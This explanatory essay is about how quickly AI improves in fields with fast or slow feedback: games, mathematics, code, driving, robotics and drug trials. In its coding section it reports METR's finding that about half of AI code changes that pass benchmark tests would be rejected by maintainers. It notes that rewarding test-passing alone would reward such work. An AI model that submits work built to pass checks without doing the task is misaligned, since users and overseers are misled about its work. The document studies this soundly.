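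When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37 percent, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. That scoring used the second-best of the ten human players as the baseline. The foundation's April paper uses the median player instead and ranks Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first, at 0.50 percent.

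| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | With the company's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* rounds the Opus 5 score to 30.2 percent. Both Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and were records when the foundation published them.

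The two columns differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with its reasoning preserved, while no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first.

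TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the comparison many reports made between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, because the two scores came from different setups. It also notes that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the memory features on and its reasoning effort set to "none". On these games, keeping track of earlier steps seems to have helped more than thinking longer.

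The standard setup is the right one for comparing companies' models. The setup with memory features seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, since people remember what they were thinking one move ago. ARC Prize found that Astra, with those features, used fewer moves than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure.

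Astra needed a lot of computation to do this. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The human players received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for finishing it. Astra's result is a clear case of computation replacing experience, at least in games where every move gets an immediate response.

### From puzzles to jobs

The count of moves starts with the game, so it leaves out any practice the model had on similar games during training. Developers can generate millions of such practice games. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that models had practised on similar tasks for the two earlier versions of the test, in which players worked out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3 used the test's number code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code.

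According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 was the first of these models whose developer could have prepared it for the new format. It improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game that combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Astra came out later, so the same doubt applies to it.

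Even if Astra had no special preparation for the games, learning to play them is different from learning a job. The games take people about 20 minutes at most, their rules stay fixed, and each has a definite way to win. A new hospital manager has to find out what colleagues want, may wait a year to learn whether a decision was right, and must remember the lessons from one month to the next. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

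The results still weaken a broad reading of Patel's argument, because a trained model can now learn a small, unfamiliar system from less experience than most people need. Training the model in the first place may be as wasteful as he says.

### What human learning proves

People are physical systems that learn a language and a profession from a few hundred million words and some years of practice, so no law of nature requires trillions of tokens. But that doesn't settle how long it would take to find a method that works in a computer. People could see from birds that flight was possible thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane.

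It is also unclear how much of the human advantage comes from a better learning algorithm. Some of it may come from inherited knowledge, and some from children's freedom to look into whatever puzzles them. If most of it comes from inherited knowledge, developers would have to recreate that knowledge, perhaps with a great deal of computation, before they could benefit from an efficient algorithm. Human learning therefore doesn't prove that better algorithms alone can solve the data shortage.

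An AI that learned as efficiently as people would need far fewer recorded examples of skills that people already have. It could learn a trade from a manual and a few months at work. But people still don't know which drugs slow ageing, even though they learn efficiently, and an AI that only matched their efficiency would have to wait for the same trials as they do.

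## Progress where results are checked at once: games, mathematics and code

In a few fields, a system can learn without recorded examples or long waits for feedback, because a computer can check each attempt within seconds. Chess is the clearest case. AlphaZero learned it without human games, using the rules to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score the result.

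### How AlphaZero taught itself

Training repeated the same cycle millions of times:

1. A neural network examines a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the final result. At first, both are random guesses.
2. Before each move, a search explores possible continuations 800 times. It favours moves that the network rates highly or that have led to promising positions, but it also tries moves it has neglected.
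3. The program counts how often the search tried each move, turns the counts into improved probabilities and picks its move from these. It does the same for the other side.
4. When the game ends, the rules give the score. Training then adjusts the network towards that score and the search's probabilities.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The search improves on the network's first guess because it looks further ahead. Suppose the network rates a move highly because it wins a pawn. If the search finds that the opponent's reply wins the queen, it spends less time on that move, and training makes the network less likely to suggest it. The next search then starts from better guesses.

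Silver and colleagues used the same method for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. For each, they generated the training games on 5,000 chips and trained the network on 64 newer ones.

| Game | Training games | Total training time | Time to overtake an earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | under 2 hours (Elmo) |
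| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |

A person who played ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the trained program won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It had also discovered on its own the twelve openings most common in a large online database of human games. Computation could replace human games because the rules of chess determine the correct result of every game, however many the chips play.

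The resulting skill was narrow. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

### From games to mathematics

Reinforcement learning with automatic checking applies a similar idea to language models. A model makes several attempts at a problem, often writing thousands of words of reasoning for each. A program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the model's code against tests. Training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

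A language model can't start from random behaviour the way AlphaZero did, because random text would almost never contain a working program and so would almost never earn a reward. The model must first be pretrained on human text until it sometimes succeeds. Automatic checking can then replace many of the worked solutions that experts would otherwise write, but the model still depends on that human text.

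Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* attributes much of AI's progress in mathematics to answers being either right or wrong. About five years ago, an OpenAI system scored 55 percent on a school mathematics test on which children aged 9 to 12 scored 60 percent. In October 2026, Mint reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved several hundred open problems, including one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

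FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally hard problems written by expert mathematicians, provides a more systematic record. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and software checks the answer.

| Model | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, January 2026 | Original | 31% |
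| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

The first and last scores come from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. It also reports that Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, now considers the test saturated. The other scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

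The two versions aren't strictly comparable, because the June 2026 update corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. But these changes can't explain most of the rise. Even if no model could have earned credit on those 19 problems, a score of 5 percent on all 50 would be only about 8 percent on the other 31.

Another worry is that OpenAI paid for the test and could see 28 of Epoch's 48 original unpublished problems, along with their solutions. There is little sign that this helped. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent of those it couldn't. Anthropic, a competitor, had no such access, but its Claude Fable 5 still reached 88 percent on the corrected version.

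### What formal proof checking adds

A correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning, and an open problem has no known answer to compare with. Mathematicians can get around both difficulties by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step without being given the result in advance. The computer checks a proof against fixed rules, much as it would check moves in chess, although people still have to decide which statements are worth proving.

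Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that uses Lean in this way. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 significant unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours. Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. The computation behind the five solutions cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test. Roughly eleven times the money therefore produced five solutions rather than two, though Epoch didn't run the extra attempts systematically.

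The scores are low partly because writing proofs in Lean is laborious. When an OpenAI model solved a different Erdős problem, its ordinary proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had added to Lean's library. So even in mathematics, a shortage of recorded knowledge can make checking laborious.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten major open problems, with a Lean proof for each. The company estimated that finding the solutions cost a total of about $2,000 in computation. An OpenAI researcher said the company had also tried other major problems without success, but the announcement gives no success rate. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, warned that the Lean proofs don't establish that all ten results prove what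 they claim to. Lean checks a proof against the statement it is given, so a mistake in translating the problem into Lean can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### How much one reward can tell a learner

Fast, correct feedback can still contain very little information. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether one attempt passed gives it on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

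bits. This is never more than one bit, and it reaches one only when success and failure are equally likely.

Take a problem that the model solves 1 percent of the time. A success is surprising and carries $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits. A failure carries only about 0.0145 bits, because the model was almost certain to fail. The average is

$$0.01 \times 6.64 + 0.99 \times 0.0145 \approx 0.08$$

bits per attempt.

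| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts needed per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 |

Results also arrive unevenly. At a 1 percent success rate, there is a 37 percent chance that a hundred attempts will all fail. By contrast, a model that is shown the right answer after giving it a 1 percent probability receives 6.64 bits of information every time.

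Dwarkesh Patel argues that RL is even weaker over a whole training run than the table suggests. He reasons that, under the scaling laws, raising the success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much computation as raising it from 1 percent to 10 percent. A model that started from nothing would therefore spend most of its training at success rates so low that rewards carry almost no information. He thinks this explains why RL often seems to bring out abilities that a pretrained model already has.

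AlphaZero largely avoided this problem. Its opponent was always as strong as itself, so neither side lost almost every game. Its search also produced a detailed target for every move, so the network had much more to learn from than one score per game. Developers can sometimes get similar benefits by arranging problems in order of difficulty or rewarding partial progress. But Patel notes that reliable ways to score a language model's unfinished reasoning have been hard to find.

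### Toby Ord's argument about inefficient RL

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much a model can learn per token in pretraining and in RL. Ord estimates that for most of pretraining, each token of text offers about three bits of new information. In RL on long reasoning problems, a model might write 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that an attempt might take a million tokens, which would make it about three million times less.

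Serial speed also matters when attempts are long. A model that writes 100 tokens a second takes almost three hours to write a million, and adding chips to run more attempts in parallel doesn't shorten that time.

Ord lists several reasons why the comparison may mislead. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may learn far less than that in pretraining. A score for partial success can carry more than one bit. Some information is also more useful than other information, such as whether a program works compared with the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Patel makes the similar point that text on the internet may contain instructions for a task but rarely shows a model how to notice and correct its own mistakes.

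A pretrained model may need only a few bits of feedback, since twenty well-chosen bits are enough to identify the best of a million approaches it already knows. Sparse rewards would work much less well for teaching a model something it knows nothing about.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the measured gains from giving OpenAI's reasoning models more computation per answer with those from giving them more reinforcement learning (RL) training. He found that RL training typically had to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times more computation per answer. He also estimates that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute, would take about a million times more RL compute.

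This estimate is rough because it builds on several others. One critic guessed that the RL increase would be closer to 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. In reply, Ord accepted that the low information per token could explain only part of the poor scaling he had observed. Developers can also improve their methods rather than only enlarging training runs.

Progress since Ord wrote in October 2025 has been fast on tasks that computers can check. FrontierMath results show that inefficient RL didn't prevent large gains on these tasks, but they can't show how much RL contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's abilities to work on both pretraining and RL.

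### Do the skills transfer?

Ord's main prediction is that RL will make models very good at the tasks developers choose, with less improvement elsewhere. Pretraining covered everything from Greek philosophy to fashion advice, so a better score on one subject usually came with improvements in many others. RL on mathematics and programming lacks this built-in variety.

His evidence comes mostly from games. DeepMind hoped that training a program on one Atari game would help it learn the next one faster, but it usually made the next one harder to learn. A program that was superhuman at Go couldn't play noughts and crosses. These programs weren't first trained on a broad range of material, as language models are, so they are an imperfect guide to how language models learn.

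Patel also sees signs of narrowness in language models, which excel at programming competitions yet leave predictable bugs in larger projects. He suspects that RL rewards a model for matching each type of problem to a familiar line of thought, because general good judgement rarely appears among its early attempts. Claude Opus 5 improved much less on Guanghan Ning's private puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3, which would fit this explanation. However, none of this measures transfer directly. Measuring it would require giving copies of one model RL on different subjects, then testing them all on subjects that none of them practised.

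Practice on mathematics and code could improve a model's abilities in fields where checking is slow, if the skills it learns transfer well. Otherwise, every new skill needs its own reinforcement learning environments.

### Who builds the practice tasks?

An RL environment needs a starting situation, tools for the model to use, a limit on its effort and a way to score the result. FrontierMath is a test rather than a training environment, but it has the same parts. The model receives a problem and can run Python code, using up to a million tokens. A programming environment might contain an old version of a real project, a reported bug and the tests that came with the human fix.

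The hard part is scoring answers correctly. Experts wrote FrontierMath, but 42 percent of its problems had errors before the 2026 update. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests of code for one particular change, so the tests can reject other correct solutions. In training, mistakes like these would punish good work or reward bad work thousands of times.

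Having models attempt the same problem many times spreads out the cost of the expert who wrote it. If a mathematician charges $100 an hour and spends 20 hours writing and checking a problem that models then attempt 1,000 times, the expert's time costs only $2 per attempt. But once a model solves the problem every time, further attempts don't improve the model. AlphaZero avoided this in chess by playing against itself, so its opponent improved along with it at no extra cost. For mathematics, people have to keep writing harder problems, and fewer of them can do so as models improve.

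Models can take over some of this work. Lean versions already existed for 50 of Bloom's 68 problems, and Epoch had AI write the other 18 and is still seeking expert review of them. In fields without an equivalent of Lean, experts also have to decide what counts as a good answer, and Reed expects progress to be "bottlenecked on signal".

### When passing the test isn't enough

A computer can test a program automatically by running it, but tests cover only part of what programmers want. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source software. A fault counts as fixed if the model's code passes the benchmark's automatic tests.

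For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 code changes written by AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68 percent of the human changes, so METR adjusted for this inconsistency by treating 68 percent as a perfect score.

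Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under human review than under automatic testing. Some changes were merely badly written, but others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the original fault.

The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller for current models. METR also thinks better instructions could remove many of the problems. The finding still matters for RL, because a developer who rewarded models only for passing these tests would reward changes that maintainers reject as much as those they accept.

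Human work can also limit how much useful software faster coding produces. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who used all the available kinds of tool, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, saved about 180 percent more batches of changes, but they worked on only 50 percent more projects and released 30 percent more finished versions.

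Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of AI tools and the human work that follows, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. A simplified version of their model shows what this means. Let $X$ be the amount of code and $h$ the amount of human work, both starting at 1 and equally important:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}h^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

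The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If code rises by 180 percent and human work stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. The example assumes equal weights and simplifies a model with several stages, but it shows why more code soon stops helping unless review speeds up too.

The study was not randomised, so developers who adopt AI tools may differ from others in ways the comparison missed. It also leaves out most software that companies build for their own use. The 0.25 figure describes how people worked with the tools available up to early 2026, and much of the human work could disappear if models learn to review code reliably.

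Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet. Developers can test a program in seconds but need months to learn whether people will keep using it.

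## Progress where tests take months or years: driving, robotics and biology

Self-driving cars improve through much the same cycle as AlphaZero. Better software can drive in harder conditions, and driving in those conditions produces more useful data for improving the software. The cycle took AlphaZero a few hours but has taken the car industry over two decades, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They attribute the difference to safety. A chess program can lose a million games without hurting anyone, but a company can't put thousands of unsafe cars on the road to learn from their mistakes. Companies therefore have to expand their driving gradually.

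Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same wherever mistakes have serious consequences and simulations are poor. Even in booking travel or answering customers, mistakes matter too much for an AI to learn freely by trial and error. Organisations also leave much of what they know unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the cycle in each industry, or even each company. For knowledge that nobody has yet, such as the effects of a new drug or economic policy, they see "hard limits", because they think societies won't, and shouldn't, allow experiments on people to grow rapidly.

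### Why a car company can't just drive more

Safety testing can limit the pace of progress. If cars crash at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of driving $m$ miles without a crash is about $e^{-rm}$. This falls to 5 percent when $rm = 3$. So after $m$ miles without a crash, a company can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below $3/m$.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to fatal accidents in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans died in crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

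A thousand cars could do it in 15 months, so this delay is different from the five years of the metformin trial. The difficulty is that nobody should send out a thousand cars before knowing roughly how safe they are. Suppose a company has driven $m$ miles without a serious crash and will risk at most $K$ such crashes in the next round, even if the true rate is as bad as $3/m$. The next round can then be at most

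$$m' = \frac{K}{3}\,m$$

miles long. With $K = 6$, the mileage can double each time. With $K = 3$, it can't grow at all. Faster computers don't appear in the formula, though they could shorten the pause between rounds while engineers fix what went wrong. Real companies can also move faster than this, because tests with human safety drivers and simulations give them other evidence that the rate is low.

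Waymo (2023), Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced its first million miles with no human driver in February 2023. By the end of June 2026, the total was 271.3 million, according to Waymo's safety data. It had doubled about eight times in 40 months, or once every five months. Waymo has reported a pace of over 4 million miles a week, at which the fleet drives another million miles in less than two days. In October 2026, TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* reported that the service was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 American metropolitan areas.

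The cars also seem to be very safe. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95 percent. That implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. Waymo did the analysis itself, but used public crash reports that other researchers can check.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account therefore fits the past well, but it would be a mistake to assume the same slow pace in the future. Real-world feedback arrived very slowly while self-driving cars were unproven, and much faster once they had a safety record. Feedback might speed up in the same way for AI in other dangerous occupations.

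### What simulation contributed

By the time Waymo reached its first million driverless miles in 2023, it had simulated tens of billions of miles, over 10,000 for every driverless one. If Waymo had learned nearly as much from a simulated mile as from a real one, it should have needed little further road testing.

Simulation is still useful for situations that are too rare or dangerous to practise. In the simplest kind, the software drives through a recording, and the other cars keep to their recorded paths whatever it does. In a closed-loop simulation, the other cars react. If the software swerves to avoid a car cutting across three lanes, the traffic beside it brakes or moves over. The software can then learn from the consequences of its own choices, which makes reinforcement learning possible.

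Waymo (2026) has since introduced a simulator that generates camera images and laser measurements of things its cars have never encountered, such as a tornado, a lion or a truck facing the wrong way. The simulator builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a huge and varied collection of videos. Computation turned existing video into driving practice, so Waymo's fleet didn't have to collect the information about tornadoes itself, but that information still came from the world.

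Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) nevertheless maintains that nothing can replace driverless miles, because they reveal situations that simulations leave out and that human supervisors resolve without noticing. Waymo has an interest in saying this because it has driven so many of these miles, and it offers no experiment to support the claim, but the claim is consistent with the company's history.

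In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) also measured how driving models improve with computation. They used 447,000 hours of driving by people, covering 5.6 million miles, to train models to predict the movements of everyone on the road and plan the car's own path. Prediction errors fell steadily with more compute, along the same kind of curve as in language models, and the models that predicted better also drove better in closed-loop simulation.

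For a given amount of compute, though, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. The compute was better used to train on more examples than to make the model larger. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because unusual situations appear rarely in driving data. Waymo's fleet now covers 5.6 million miles in about ten days, so ordinary driving data is no longer scarce, but examples of rare events and proof that the car handles them safely still are.

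Money has also been a constraint, because a company whose owners were less willing to accept losses would have had to drive fewer miles. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, according to TechCentral.ie.

Regulation seems to have mattered less. Narayanan and Kapoor describe American rules for self-driving cars as light, backed by the threat of losing a licence. They argue that the less cautious companies progressed more slowly. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Examples from a handful of companies can't prove the argument, but skipping safety work clearly didn't help Cruise or Uber succeed sooner.

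### Robots need data that nobody has recorded

Robots that pack boxes or fold laundry have to touch objects, which cars are supposed to avoid doing. This contact makes robot data harder to collect than driving data and much harder to simulate.

Robots have far less training data than large models of text and images, a shortage that Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the 100,000-year data gap. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he writes that a person would need about that long to read and view the material used to train one of those models. A robot needs video paired with the exact commands that moved its motors. The largest such dataset he knew of held about one year of video and commands, which many people and robots working in parallel had recorded in less than a year. At that rate, he notes,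 a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years.

The figure shows how large the gap is, but it is a poor forecast because companies can buy more robots. If the total doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years. Collection has already grown faster than that. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist said that its GEN-0 model had learned from 270,000 hours of physical handling, about 31 years' worth, and that it was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, reaching 100,000 years' worth would take about 1,700 more years. If the weekly amount doubled every year, it would take about 11. Generalist also reported that its models improved predictably with more data, although these are a company's claims about its own product.

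Robots may not need 100,000 years of data. That figure is based on the amount of data used to train language models, which learn very inefficiently. A child can stack cups after two or three years of handling things. A robot that learned even a hundredth as efficiently would need a few hundred years of data, which a few hundred robots could collect in one year.

Goldberg says simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but not for robots that grasp. Whether a glass slips depends on friction between microscopic surfaces and on tiny changes of shape as the fingers press on it. An error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop the glass. A faster computer doesn't help much, because the simulator lacks accurate measurements of the surfaces.

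One way around this is to simulate so many different surfaces that the real one resembles some of them. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation while randomly varying friction, sizes and other properties. An ordinary program worked out which way to turn the cube, so the hand only had to learn to make the turns. After about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the physical hand could finish a moderately scrambled cube 60 percent of the time and the hardest scrambles 20 percent of the time. Computation did replace measurement, but very inefficiently.

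Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding clothes. But researchers can't yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture, and a video doesn't record how hard someone squeezed.

Goldberg's own solution is to put robots to work before they are general-purpose. Engineers can combine learned models with older methods based on geometry and physics so that a robot does one job reliably enough for customers to pay for it. The robot then collects data as it works, which the company uses to teach it a related job. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million parcels. The machines later learned to stack parcels too.

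Ambi has about seven seconds of data on each of a great many parcels, but this data covers only parcel sorting and wouldn't teach a robot to do laundry. Although Goldberg has a commercial stake in this approach, the economics make sense because customers pay for the robots while the data accumulates.

Robotics is short of data, but feedback usually comes quickly. A robot can detect within seconds whether it has dropped a parcel. More robots in more places would produce more useful data almost immediately, so the main obstacles are cost and lack of variety, which money can overcome. In much of biology, by contrast, experiments take time to produce results.

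### What AlphaFold had to start with

AlphaFold shows how much computation can achieve once somebody has collected the right data. The version that DeepMind presented in 2020 learned from about 170,000 measured protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories had been adding to since 1971. DeepMind said that training took only a few weeks on 128 processor cores, a much smaller system than the 5,000 chips used to play AlphaZero's games.

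AlphaFold can now predict in minutes or hours a protein structure that a laboratory might have spent months measuring. Amodei considers it a proof of principle because it did much better than physical models carefully designed over decades. He is right that intelligence was the missing input by 2020, though in 1980 the missing input would have been data.

The crucial unknown is how many other archives could yield similar discoveries through better analysis. The Protein Data Bank is unusually good because it stores one well-defined kind of fact in a standard form, and researchers can check a prediction against a new measurement. Most biological data is messier, as Amodei himself says. He used to specialise in measuring large numbers of proteins at once, and the methods often couldn't show which cells the proteins came from.

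### Laboratories run by language models

An AI can also order new experiments instead of waiting for an archive of data. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a laboratory in which GPT-5 designed experiments, robots carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. The goal was to make proteins more cheaply in a mixture of cell components, without growing living cells. In six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 recipes for the mixture, and the best one cut the cost of making the protein by 40 percent from the previous record.

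Testing the recipes in six rounds of about 6,000 each was a good use of parallel experiments because the reactions take hours. The robots made it easy to test many recipes at once, and there were only six waits before the model got new results.

OpenAI demonstrated the saving on only one protein, and people still had to prepare materials and look after the equipment. A conventional optimisation program using the same robots might have achieved some of the saving. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the benefits of a fast automated loop than for the benefits of adding a language model to it.

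Language models have been less useful to people who lack laboratory skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Of those with language models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without.

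With about 77 people in each group, those percentages represent four and five people. The trial rules out a dramatic improvement, but not a modest effect in either direction. The models also date from mid-2025 and are well behind today's. Even so, a written answer doesn't give a beginner the manual skill to handle cells without contaminating them, and a beginner may discover a mistake only days later, when the cells die. An experienced biologist or a robot could get much more from the same advice.

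A recent dispute shows how hard it can be to say what an AI contributed to a discovery. In September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

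Both accounts can be true. Claude may have supplied an idea the group had missed, but if it relied on the group's findings, the announcement leaves out most of the time the discovery took. We can't measure how much Claude sped things up without knowing how much longer the group would have taken without it. An afternoon of good reasoning at the end of a four-year project might have saved three years or three weeks.

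### Which parts of a drug trial can AI shorten?

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. The US Food and Drug Administration says phase 1, which mainly tests safety, takes several months. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works and takes several months to two years. Phase 3 tests it on hundreds or thousands of patients and takes one to four years.

So far, AI has mostly shortened the work before phase 1. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on that target. The company says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug, which often takes several years.

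Then the drug had to go through trials like any other. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, gave 71 patients rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. At the highest dose, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while it fell by 20 in the placebo group. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients and the main purpose was to test safety. A larger, longer trial is needed to show whether the benefit is real and lasts.

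Even a very good AI can't always learn the answer from hospital records and skip the trial. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the health-software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. A more careful analyst could have caught that error. But records often don't show why a patient received a drug, and analysis can't recover the reason if nobody wrote it down.

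Amodei has a better argument for faster trials. He thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The standard formula for comparing two groups supports him. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average improvement of $\Delta$, when patients' results vary with a standard deviation of $s$, each group needs about

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

patients. If the improvement is a fifth of a standard deviation, each group needs 400 people. If it is four times as large, 25 are enough. So an AI that designed much better drugs would also make them much cheaper to test.

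Amodei's example is the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months, though he thinks two months would have been possible. The trials finished quickly because the vaccines worked very well, but also because so many people were catching the disease. When a disease develops slowly, a powerful drug reduces the number of patients a trial needs more than it shortens the trial. Even a trial of a perfect drug against dementia has to run until people in the placebo group become ill.

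Regulation causes some of the delay, and weak drugs cause a lot of it. Researchers can also lose time by choosing poor measurements or lacking good ones, as they do for ageing. Before an early marker of ageing can replace long trials, somebody has to show that a change in it predicts longer life, and the first study to do so has to be a long one.

### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in a decade

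Amodei predicts that powerful AI would give biology and medicine 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. That period begins only once AI systems outperform the best human experts and can run experiments themselves, so evidence up to 2026 can test his reasoning but cannot refute his prediction.

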